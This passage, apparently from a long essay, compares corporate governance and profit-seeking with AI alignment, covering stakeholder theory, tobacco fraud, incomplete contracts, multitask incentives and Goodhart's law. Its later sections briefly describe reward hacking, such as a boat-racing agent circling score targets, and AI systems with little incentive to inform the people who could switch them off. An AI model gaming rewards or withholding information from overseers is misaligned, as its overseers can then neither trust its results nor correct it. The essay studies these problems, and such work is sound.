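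Bebchuk and Tallarita also want to protect stakeholders but think that relying on managers to do it would fail. Directors would first have to decide whose interests count. If a company moves a factory, should they weigh the jobs lost in the old town against the jobs created in the new one? Should they consider a competitor's employees, or people on the other side of the world harmed by the company's emissions? They would then have to compare unlike things, such as workers' peace of mind and shareholders' dividends. The interests of shareholders and other stakeholders often conflict. Even after a profitable company has made every pay rise that benefits its shareholders, it could still pay its staff more and its shareholders less.

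Supporters of stakeholder governance usually leave such choices to the directors. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that directors have little reason to favour stakeholders, because shareholders elect the board and executives' pay depends largely on the share price. They and Kobi Kastiel studied more than a hundred company sales in states where the law let directors consider other groups when negotiating. The directors and executives bargained for higher prices for shareholders and benefits for themselves, but generally obtained nothing for employees, suppliers or local communities. This was true whether the law allowed directors to consider those groups or required them to.

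A sale is a severe test because the executives may be about to leave and will not have to work with the staff afterwards. A company that expects to stay in a town has stronger reasons to keep the town's goodwill. Still, employees most need someone to bargain for them during a sale, and the pluralistic and instrumental views differ in this kind of conflict.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that if managers owed duties to everyone, no one could hold them to account. A chief executive could defend a missed profit target as protecting workers, or layoffs as protecting the company's future. Shareholders would find it harder to object, and most proposals give stakeholders neither a vote nor a right to sue. Public pressure for laws that would help stakeholders might also weaken. Bebchuk and Tallarita would rather have governments protect stakeholders directly, for example through labour law, consumer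 regulation and carbon taxes.

William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali argue in their reply, *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), that the present system has forced business leaders to concentrate on share prices and quarterly earnings while neglecting the health of their companies and of society. They concede that a broader duty would not solve every problem, but they consider it urgent, partly to preserve public faith in the corporation.

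However, Bebchuk and Tallarita proposed legislation, not inaction. The reply is stronger if legislatures are deadlocked, because then the realistic alternative to an imperfect duty may be no protection at all. Even then, to show that the duty would protect anyone, its supporters would need evidence that managers use their freedom as hoped. Savitt also has a professional interest in the question. He practises at Wachtell Lipton, a law firm whose co-founder Martin Lipton has argued since 1979 that directors should be able to reject takeover bids out of concern for employees and communities. The firm had issued its own rebuttal, *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020).

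The economist Colin Mayer offered a different defense of stakeholder governance, arguing that business leaders make hard choices without clear answers all the time. This is true, and managers also face trade-offs when shareholders disagree morally. Bebchuk and Tallarita accept that hard choices alone are no reason to reject stakeholder governance. They object that nobody outside the boardroom can tell whether a director has balanced competing interests honestly, so the outcome depends on the director's incentives.

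### What American law requires

Many people believe that American law compels companies to maximise profit. When Martin Shkreli's company, Turing, raised the price of the drug Daraprim about fifty-fold, he said that Delaware law obliged him to do everything he could for his shareholders' financial return. Hart and Zingales think he was mistaken, since he could have kept the price down and explained that a huge increase would ruin the company's reputation, as it did.

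The belief comes from two cases. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Henry Ford wanted to hold back dividends, expand production and sell cars more cheaply so that more Americans could afford one. The Dodge brothers, who were shareholders, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford to pay a dividend, but it let him expand production.

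The two men who controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist took defensive measures against eBay, a minority shareholder, and said they were protecting the site's public-spirited culture. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court held that they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted eBay's money. Founders can now choose to form a Delaware public benefit corporation instead, whose directors must balance profit against other interests.

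In practice, directors have a lot of freedom because of the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess a business decision unless something exceptional is wrong with it, such as directors enriching themselves. Delaware directors have a formal duty to act in the interests of the company and its stockholders, but a board that raises wages or reduces pollution can nearly always say that this will increase profits in the long run, and a judge will rarely ask whether that is true. Ford and the owners of craigslist got into legal trouble largely because they were open about having other aims.

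Hart and Zingales criticise the rule because it protects managers who disguise a social goal as a financial one, which prevents shareholders from discussing how much profit they would give up. The rule also leaves the choice to managers alone. If every Amazon shareholder wanted less plastic in the ocean, the chief executive could follow their wishes but would not have to.

Other rules widen this freedom. During the hostile takeovers of the 1980s and 1990s, most states passed "constituency statutes" that let directors consider groups besides shareholders. Managers who wanted protection from takeovers lobbied for these laws. All of them mention employees and customers, and almost half add a general phrase covering any other relevant factor. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has long held that executives may take ethical considerations into account.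 *The perils of a stakeholderist corporate law reform* (Gatti and Ondersma, 2023) quotes the institute's 2022 draft on corporate governance. The draft describes raising the corporation's economic value as the core objective everywhere, but notes that jurisdictions differ on whether this is for the shareholders alone.

American directors therefore have a legal duty that favours shareholders, but wide freedom in how they carry it out. Much of the pressure to make a profit comes from shareholders' votes, executives' pay and the threat of a takeover rather than from this duty. Hart and Zingales call the resulting loss of social commitments "amoral drift".

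### The Business Roundtable's pledge

In 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement that put shareholders first. In August 2019 it replaced that statement with one in which 181 chief executives committed themselves to "deliver value to all" of their stakeholders. The American companies they led were worth more than $11 trillion, over a third of the country's stock market. Newspapers described the new statement as a historic change.

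Bebchuk and Tallarita tested whether the companies had treated the pledge as a real change of purpose. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so they should have voted on this one if it was real. Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote to 173 companies whose chief executives had signed the pledge and asked who had approved the decision. Forty-eight companies gave a clear answer. In 47 of them the chief executive had approved it without a board vote, and in one the board had approved it.

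Nearly three-quarters of the companies gave no usable answer, so the result may not hold for all of them, though Bebchuk and Tallarita saw no reason to think these companies were more likely to have consulted their boards. Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, gave a more charitable explanation for the finding. He said that most signatories believed they were already running their companies this way and therefore did not need approval. JPMorgan, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable at the time, made a similar claim when a shareholder asked what it would change. If they were right, the pledge was sincere, but stakeholders could expect the same treatment as before.

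As a second test, Bebchuk and Tallarita reviewed the governance guidelines of all the public companies that had signed. Boards approve these guidelines, which often state the goal that directors should pursue. The review gave detailed results for the twenty American companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board. By September 2020, ten of the twenty had amended their guidelines, but nine of these had not changed the wording about corporate purpose. The tenth, S&P Global, added that addressing other stakeholders' concerns advances shareholders' interests, which is the instrumental view. Johnson & Johnson, whose chief executive had led the Roundtable's committee on corporate governance, still required its directors to act "in the long-term interests of our shareholders".

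Guidelines are an imperfect measure, since a company can raise wages without changing them. But the signatories had announced a new purpose, and the guidelines are a reasonable place to look for it because boards state their purpose there. Together, the guidelines and the missing votes make it likely that most signatories did not expect to give up profit for anyone.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that stakeholder governance then met a significant backlash, led by opponents of "ESG", the practice of judging companies by environmental, social and governance standards as well as by profit. Many companies retreated from their commitments. Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, had used his annual letters to urge other chief executives to consider their stakeholders, but in his March 2023 letter he wrote that it was not the role of companies, including asset managers,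 to be the "environmental police". The pledge had given stakeholders no vote and no right to sue, so they could not hold companies to it.

### Many principals, one decision

A company with a single owner has one person's wishes to follow. When several people's wishes count, someone has to combine them. AI developers face the same problem when they decide whose values a model should follow.

The same shareholder preferences can lead to different decisions depending on how they are combined. In the Costco example, suppose that two of the three equal shareholders give other people's welfare 30 percent of the weight of their own, and the third gives it 90 percent. Stopping the antibiotics is then worth −10 to each of the first two and +50 to the third. They would vote two to one against stopping, though the third shareholder could pay the other two to agree and still come out ahead. Adding up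 the gains and losses would favor stopping, but this method relies on shareholders honestly reporting how much they care, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Hart and Zingales accept majority voting as a reasonable second best.

AI developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. These judgments usually show which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so pooling the judgments can override a minority with a great deal at stake, much as the vote at Costco does. The people who judge the answers are also a small part of the public the model will affect, just as shareholders are only some of the people a company affects.

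Researchers on "pluralistic alignment" have looked for ways to avoid a single averaged answer. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described how a model could present the range of reasonable views, let each user steer it towards a particular outlook, or give answers in the same proportions as a given population would. The steerable model resembles an arrangement that Hart and Zingales favour for shareholders. Each investor picks a set of voting guidelines, such as one written for Catholic or climate-minded investors, and a fund votes her shares accordingly.

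This kind of choice works well when each person can have what they want, but it cannot settle a decision that binds everyone. Costco either gives its chickens antibiotics or does not, and investors who have chosen different guidelines will still vote against each other. Likewise, a model either helps a user with a plan that endangers the neighbours or refuses, and its decision affects the neighbours even though they did not choose its settings.

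For such decisions, the positions on corporate purpose have close counterparts in AI. A model that does what its user wants, within the law and the developer's rules, is like Friedman's executive, and it will not count any harm that the rules fail to cover. A model that weighs everyone's interests for itself is closer to the manager in stakeholder theory. Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection applies to it, because the people it affects may be unable to check how it weighed their interests and cannot vote it out. Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering reduces the problem, since nobody needs to choose weights when people already agree that one outcome is better. Where people disagree, somebody has to choose, and for most AI models that is the developer, which is usually a company with shareholders.

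## How far does profit-seeking already serve the public?

Profit is a measurable proxy for something people want more. Hardly anyone outside a company cares about its profit for its own sake, but economists have long argued that a company pursuing profit will usually make things other people value. The argument holds well in some markets and badly in others, and researchers have tried to measure both the benefits and the harm.

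### Why profit can track public benefit

Suppose a company makes a table from $60 worth of wood, labour and electricity, and sells it for $80 to someone who would have paid $100. The company gains $20 and so does the buyer. In a competitive market, other businesses would have paid roughly $60 for the same wood, labour and electricity, so the profit is evidence that the table is worth more to its buyer than those inputs were worth elsewhere. If nobody will pay $60 for the table, the company loses money and has a reason to stop making it.

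Profit-seeking can serve the public without anyone having to know very much. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), using the example of tin. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin, though few of them know why the price rose or need to. A central planner would have to collect all that information before telling each factory what to do.

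Competition affects who gets the gain. If a rival offers the same table for $65, the first company has to come close to that price, and the buyer keeps about $35 of the $40 gain. The company earns less, although the table is as useful as before. So profit can be a good guide to what is worth making but a poor measure of how much good a company does.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from innovation goes to innovators. If they kept most of the savings from better methods, profits should rise noticeably with productivity. He compared the two in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the value of technological advances. Buyers received nearly all the rest through lower prices. The figure is an average for the whole economy, so it is a poor guide to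 any one company. It is also based on market output statistics, which leave out most pollution.

### Where the argument breaks down

Profit is a reliable guide to what serves the public only if buyers have alternatives and know what they are buying. Prices must also include every serious cost, and courts must be able to stop companies from cheating.

A company without competitors can earn more by selling less. Suppose a table costs $60 to make, and one customer would pay $100 for one while another would pay $70. Under strong competition, the price falls to near $60 and both buy. A sole seller that has to charge everyone the same price earns $40 by selling one table at $100, but only $20 by selling two at $70. It therefore charges $100, and the second customer goes without, even though a table is worth more to her than it costs to make.

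Economists disagree about how common this has become. Jan De Loecker and colleagues studied company accounts from across the American economy and found in 2020 that markups had risen over recent decades. Grieco, Murry and Yurukoglu (2023), in *The Evolution of Market Power in the US Automobile Industry*, found the opposite for cars. They used sales data and surveys of which other car each buyer had considered to estimate how easily customers would switch. Between 1980 and 2018, the typical gap between a car's price and the cost of making one more fell from 32.5 to 18.5 percent of the price. The buyers' share of the total possible gain rose from 62 to 82 percent.

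Grieco and colleagues attribute most of the buyers' gain to better cars and cheaper production, and less to the growth in imports. Their result depends on an assumption about how manufacturers set prices, though markups also fell under the other assumptions they tried. The study covers one industry and does not count how cars affect people other than their buyers.

Those effects on outsiders are externalities, and carbon emissions are the largest one that economists have tried to measure company by company. A power station pays for its coal but often pays little or nothing for the damage its carbon dioxide does to crops, property and health. Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer's *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages* (2023) covers about 15,000 listed companies. It multiplies each company's direct emissions by $190, the Biden administration's estimate of the damage from one more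 ton, and divides the result by operating profit. Their summary, *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?* (2025), puts the average at about 44 percent of profits. For American companies it gives two lower figures, 18.5 and 25.7 percent. At the $51 a ton that the Obama administration used, the world average would be about 12 percent.

Utilities, materials, energy and transport cause 89 percent of the carbon damage. Insurance Journal's *How Much Would Carbon Damage Cost if Corporations Paid for Their Emissions?* (2023) reports that utilities' average damage was more than twice their profits. Companies in the same business also differ widely. Among diesel railways, damages came to 31 percent of profits at the dirtier end and under 15 percent at the cleaner end, which suggests that companies could avoid some of the harm without giving up the product.

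The figures do not show how much of the damage is the fault of companies rather than their customers, as Greenstone and colleagues accept. The economist Paul Romer told the Associated Press (2023) that when he moved from New York to Boston, the van's emissions counted against the removal company, but if that company had closed he would have driven his belongings himself. The method also omits the fuel that drivers burn, so oil companies look cleaner than they would if their products counted. Most of the data are a commercial provider's estimates, because most companies do not report their emissions.

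*Carbon Burden* (2024), by Lubos Pastor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor, estimates the present value of the damage from American companies' future emissions, their "carbon burden", at 131 percent of the total value of their shares. A brief of the same name from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (2024) adds that for 77 percent of companies the damage exceeds their market value. If only direct emissions count, the proportion of companies falls to 13 percent. Investors demand a somewhat higher return from companies with larger carbon burdens, but this makes those companies pay for only a small fraction of the damage.

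Some companies make money by breaking the law, and not all of them are caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that in normal times only about one corporate fraud in three is detected. The estimate relies on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen after its client Enron, an energy company, failed in 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen. They had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched them for similar frauds. The paper estimates the detection rate from the difference between how many frauds came to light at these companies and at others, counting only frauds that had begun before the scandal.

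In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were engaged in a fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate gives an estimate of about 10 percent engaged in fraud, detected or not (margin of error 7 to 14 percent). The true figure is higher if some frauds escaped even the extra scrutiny, and lower if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, though Dyck and colleagues found little sign that they were. By 2004 to 2006, when the scrutiny had faded, the difference between Andersen's former clients and other companies was no longer statistically significant.

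"Fraud" here means alleged securities fraud, or misleading investors. The data are from 1998 to 2005, and the companies settled the cases out of court, so no judge ruled on whether they had meant to deceive. Shareholders bear the estimated cost, 1.6 percent of the value of all shares each year, so this is mainly a failure of direct alignment. But the same scheme can also harm customers. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, fixed prices with its rival Christie's, then failed to tell its investors that much of its income depended on the arrangement.

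### Cigarettes

Millions of people bought cigarettes without knowing how harmful they were, and the manufacturers worked to keep them from finding out. The reasoning in the table example would still count those sales as a great public benefit, because the buyers willingly paid far more than the cigarettes cost to make.

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to growing public fear about smoking and health. The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) recounts that the companies agreed not to advertise any brand as less risky than the others. This removed one of the main ways competition informs buyers. A company with a safer cigarette would normally have reason to advertise that fact, which would also alert its rivals' customers to the danger. On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A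 Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. For more than forty years afterwards, the industry maintained that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer.

People inside the tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking caused disease, and their own research made them increasingly sure of it. They also knew that nicotine was addictive and designed cigarettes to sustain the addiction. Some of their most effective marketing was for "light" and low-tar brands, which they sold to smokers who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting. By the early 1970s the companies understood that these smokers made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply, smoking more or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in as much tar as before.

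The US government sued in 1999 under a law against racketeering. After a nine-month trial, a federal judge ruled on August 17, 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. In the judge's words, which the Justice Department's *Tobacco Companies to Begin Issuing Court-Ordered Statements in Tobacco Racketeering Suit* (2017) quotes, they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public". The judge found that they had falsely denied:

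- that smoking harms health and is addictive;
- that they manipulated nicotine levels to sustain addiction;
- that they marketed cigarettes to young people;
- that secondhand smoke causes disease.

The companies had also misrepresented light cigarettes as less harmful and suppressed research and documents. But the government failed to prove that they had deliberately held back workable designs for less dangerous cigarettes. The judge saw no need to restrain Liggett, a smaller manufacturer that had by then admitted that smoking causes cancer and helped the authorities.

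The appeals court upheld most of the ruling in May 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The penalties were mild for a fraud of this size. The appeals court had decided in 2005 that the racketeering law did not allow the government to take the companies' past profits, and the judge instead ordered them to publish corrections. The companies delayed publication with appeals until November 2017 and resisted displaying the corrections in shops for even longer. According to Tobacco Control Laws, a database of tobacco litigation, nearly 200,000 stores displayed the signs from October 2023 to June 2025. One of the corrections, reproduced in the Justice Department's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*, said that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans a day.

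Once damages exceed what a company can pay, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to avoid further harm. In 2015, for example, a Quebec court awarded about C$15 billion to some 100,000 smokers and former smokers, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2019. Insurance Journal's *Canada Court Approves $23 Billion Settlement to End Big Tobacco Lawsuits* (2025) reports that the Canadian units of three tobacco companies then sought bankruptcy protection. By the time a court approved a settlement in March 2025, they faced claims of roughly C$1 trillion from across the country. They will pay C$32.5 billion over twenty years. Lici's *Historic settlement approved, tobacco companies live on* (2025) explains that they could not have paid the full amount.

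### Outside checks, and how companies weaken them

Friedman's case for profit assumed honest competition, and no society relies on companies' goodwill for that. Governments forbid some conduct and can tax other kinds, so that pollution, for example, reduces the polluter's profit. People can sue a company that injures them. Customers and workers can leave for a competitor, and unions can bargain or strike when moving is difficult. Reporters and scientists expose what companies hide, often with help from employees, and customers who learn of it can stop buying.

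These checks depend on one another, and most depend on information. Smokers could not punish a company for a danger they doubted, and legislators were slower to act while the science seemed unsettled. The tobacco companies weakened several checks at once by paying for favourable research through bodies that looked independent and by destroying documents.

Companies also try to influence the rules directly by lobbying. Lobbying has a legitimate use, since lawmakers often need to hear from the businesses that a law will affect. But a company that stands to lose $500 million from a bill has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while a citizen who stands to gain $5 probably won't write a letter. Lawmakers therefore tend to hear much more from the company than from the citizens who would benefit.

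It is hard to tell whether lobbying changes the result, because companies may spend most on the fights they expect to win or the ones they fear losing. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode addressed this problem in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019) by studying the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate did not. While it was pending, people could bet on its chances in an online prediction market. Meng and Rode used the movements in each listed company's share price as those odds changed to estimate what the company stood to gain or lose, then compared the estimate with its spending on lobbying.

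Companies lobbied on both sides, but those that expected to lose from the bill spent more effectively. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost of $60 billion in climate damage. The share prices and spending are observed, but the 13-point estimate comes from a model of how lobbying affects votes, and Meng and Rode call this part of their evidence suggestive.

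### Can the gains and harms be added up?

Even with perfect competition and no pollution, companies seeking profit give more weight to the wants of people with more money to spend. A company may earn more from selling a $500 face cream than from selling a medicine to a poor family that would spend its last $20 on it, even though the medicine matters far more to the family than the cream does to its buyer.

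Allcott, Montanari and colleagues (2023), in *An Economic View of Corporate Social Impact*, tried to correct for this by giving more weight to dollars that go to poorer people. They asked what society would lose if a company disappeared and its competitors stayed. They surveyed 3,500 people to find out how much customers depended on each of 74 large companies, asking, for example, whether they would keep buying from a company if it raised its prices by 25%. They then added workers' and owners' gains and subtracted harms such as carbon emissions and the future illnesses of smokers.

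The benefit to customers was by far the largest item in the calculation. Walmart's grocery business had the highest total, $151 billion a year, because it serves many people on low incomes who said they would find it hard to shop elsewhere. Philip Morris had the lowest, at minus $17 billion. Car makers, oil companies and most airlines had positive totals despite their emissions, though the average oil company's total turned negative when Allcott and colleagues doubled the assumed damage from each ton of carbon.

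This can be consistent with the carbon estimates because a company can do damage that is large compared with what its owners earn but small compared with what its customers gain. Damages equal to 44 percent of profits are only about 3 percent of revenue, and customers gain value beyond the price they pay.

Still, there is no agreed total for any company, let alone for companies in general. Allcott and colleagues present their figures as a proof of concept. They leave out political lobbying and effects on suppliers' workers, and they do not allow for competitors eventually replacing the products of a company that disappeared. Commercial ratings of companies' social performance bear almost no relation to Allcott and colleagues' results. No one can simply combine the other estimates either, because Nordhaus measured half a century of gains from technology, Greenstone and colleagues measured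 a year's emissions, and Dyck and colleagues measured shareholders' losses.

Even a reliable total of a company's benefits and harms would not show who bears the harms. A chemical company might make something useful for a million customers while poisoning a few hundred people downstream, and the customers' gains do nothing for the people who are ill. Asking whether the public is better off with the company than without it also sets a low standard, because the company could often have kept the product and prevented the harm. People who disagree about whether the factory should close may well agree that it should have installed a filter. By Korinek and Balwit's test, that agreement is enough to call the company socially misaligned, however large its net benefit.

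## Why do companies pursue the target and miss the purpose?

Profit is a proxy for public benefit, and managers use further proxies for profit. The directors of a bank cannot listen to every conversation at every branch, so they count the accounts each branch opens. Employees who try to raise that number may do things that neither the bank nor its customers wanted. Economists argue that this problem can arise in any delegation because nobody can write down in advance everything the agent should do.

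### Contracts with gaps

A principal who could foresee everything would write a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018, formally published 2019) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. It looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

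They argue that AI developers face the same difficulty when they write a reward function, the rule that tells a system in training how much each action is worth. The causes correspond closely:

| Why something is missing | Example in a contract | Example in a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | A hurricane destroys the crop | A vase stands in a robot's path |
| Covering it costs too much | Lawyers' fees would exceed the likely loss | Engineers would need months to code for rare events |
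| Nobody can verify or express it | A court cannot measure a builder's courtesy | No known method turns considerate driving into a score |
| The designers plan to fill it in later | The parties expect to renegotiate | The developer expects to revise the reward after a trial |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. The problem is larger for language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete contract for such a model would need the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt.

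People get by with incomplete contracts because other institutions fill the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and the contract does not mention the vase in her way. She walks around it. If she broke it, the employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. A court would treat reasonable care as an implied term of the contract. A robot that is rewarded for each box and not penalized for breaking the vase will knock it over.

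A rule against breaking things would not fully solve this. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should hurry and let the vase fall, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a given setting, and count that condemnation against those actions. In law, the related idea of implied authority lets an agent take steps that the principal never spelled out. Riedl and Desai compare it with value alignment in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), but add that computer scientists have paid too little attention to the agent's loyalty and to the third parties it deals with.

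Part of the gap has narrowed since 2018. Current language models have learned enough from human writing to explain why the worker should avoid the vase, and when she should not bother. But a system can predict that people would condemn an action and still take it if training has rewarded it for something else.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

Custom and the courts don't fill every gap in a contract, so someone has to decide what happens in the rest. The economist Oliver Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, calls the right to make these decisions the residual control right. On his account, owning an asset means having the right to decide how it is used wherever a contract doesn't specify.

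Hart's example is a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, he could order the change and replace a manager who refused. But the mine's manager would then need his permission to try a better way of running it, and he could claim part of the gain, so she would have less reason to look for one.

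The party with residual control can also use it to meet a target at the expense of the purpose. *Popular information* (2016), the Nobel committee's summary of Hart's work, describes his analysis of private prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. A government cannot specify every aspect of a decent prison in a contract, so a private contractor makes the remaining decisions. Because the contractor keeps what it saves, its incentive to cut costs is typically too strong, and quality suffers.

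In a company, the board and the managers it appoints hold most of the residual control. An employment contract can therefore be short, since managers will give instructions as the need arises. But the right to decide is of little use to someone who does not know what is going on. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the distinction to AI. A person may have the right to switch a system off but not know enough to tell when to use it, and the system may have little incentive to provide that information.

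Eric Maskin and Tirole raised a serious challenge to Hart's theory. They argued that people who cannot describe future events may still foresee what those events would be worth to them, and could write a contract that gets them to reveal this information later. If so, gaps in contracts alone do not explain why ownership matters. VoxEU, an economics website, reports that the argument led Hart to leave residual control out of nearly all his recent work. The objection applies to one explanation of why firms exist, but actual employment contracts still leave most decisions open.

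### Paying for part of the job

Managers who cannot specify a whole job often reward the part they can count. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, Kerr (1995) describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers who received too little complained, while those who received too much usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company's system of pay rises also produced good attendance rather than the good work it hoped for. An outstanding worker got 5 percent, an ordinary one 4 percent and a grossly negligent one 3 percent, but anyone absent or late three times in six months could lose the whole 4 or 5 percent.

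Kerr argues that this happens because simple numbers are appealing and some parts of a job are easier to see than others. He also allows for hypocrisy, since the people who set the rewards may be getting what they want. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve contradictory goals, and that it can be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. An outsider who sees a mismatch between a company's rewards and its stated aims therefore cannot assume that its managers made a mistake.

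Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed mathematically how a reward for one task can damage another. Suppose a banker spends *s* hours on sales and *c* hours on care, which means finding out what customers need and advising them well. Her bank can measure sales but not care. It pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* for each hour of sales work. An hour of either task is equally tiring, so the cost of her effort, *C*, depends only on the total. Her payoff is:

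wage + *b* × *s* − *C*(*s* + *c*)

If she moves an hour from care to sales, her total hours and effort stay the same, but her pay rises by *b*. She gains from every move, so even a tiny bonus leads her to give up care altogether. Without a bonus, she earns the same however she divides her time, so she has no reason not to divide it as the bank asks.

Now suppose she has ten hours, and her work is worth the square root of *s* × *c* to the bank.

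| Hours of sales | Hours of care | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus moves the bank from the top row to the bottom one. She might also work fourteen hours instead of ten to earn it, but fourteen hours of sales and none of care are still worth nothing. The bank does best by paying her a fixed wage, even though it can measure her sales perfectly.

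This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the banker will work ten hours without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do a certain amount of work for its own sake, and a fixed wage would achieve little with someone who isn't. The other is that sales are worthless without care. In many jobs, neglecting one task does less damage, and people do not switch so completely between tasks. For those cases, Holmström and Milgrom derive a more general rule. If the employer can measure sales perfectly and cannot measure care at all, the best bonus is:

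*b* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on sales, and *B*₂ is the value of an extra unit of effort on care. The fraction is the amount of care the worker drops for each extra unit of effort on sales. The employer should therefore pay a bonus equal to the value of the extra sales effort minus the value of the care it displaces. If those two values are equal, the best bonus is zero.

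An employer who cannot reward care directly can thus encourage it by paying less for whatever competes with it. This may explain why most employees receive fixed pay. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where the owner of a franchised restaurant kept at least 90 percent of sales, but the manager of an identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus. Unlike the manager, the franchise owner also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason to look after it. Holmström and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include penalties for lateness, since a hurried builder may do worse work. But they acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners change their plans so often that the deadline would lose its force.

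A bonus can also pay for work that creates no value. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a measure that rises both when an employee does the main task and when she manipulates the figures. A stronger bonus then produces more real work and more manipulation, and the employer pays for both. He cites Atlanta's public schools, where officials judged teachers by their pupils' test results. Investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers.

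*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI, where "reward hacking" means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. An advantage of studying this problem in AI is the unusually transparent structure of the performance measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the developers of a self-driving car might have to reward speed less than they could, so that the car also learns to make room for other drivers. The comparison with companies is limited because a bank can pay a fixed wage and still get useful work, while a model trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, learns nothing from a reward that never varies.

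### What pressure does to a measure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control the economy. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Taken literally, this is too strong, because many targets do some good. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a more exact account of what happens under very strong selection for high proxy scores. The result depends on whether the true goal or the discrepancy between that goal and the proxy has more extreme values. If the true goal does, the highest scores mostly reflect real success, and pushing for them remains useful. As extreme discrepancies become more common, further pressure first becomes useless and then harmful, because the cases with the highest scores are worse than those with slightly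 lower ones.

A bank that ranks its branches by new accounts could end up rewarding fraud. Among ordinary branches, one that opens 10 percent more accounts may well be giving better service, but one that opens ten times as many as its neighbours is probably not ten times better. Only so many people nearby want an account, while a clerk with access to customer records can create thousands of fake ones.

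Laws and safety standards are targets too, because companies have to meet them. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that a company maximising profit under legal limits will tend to end up exactly at those limits, as an optimising machine does. By their test, a rule is holding a company back if the company could earn more without it. Companies' spending on lobbying against rules suggests that this is common. LaCroix and Bengio concede that the mathematics does not hold for every kind of optimisation problem. Where it does hold, a small mistake in setting a limit can allow serious harm, because companies will operate right at it.

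### Wells Fargo's accounts

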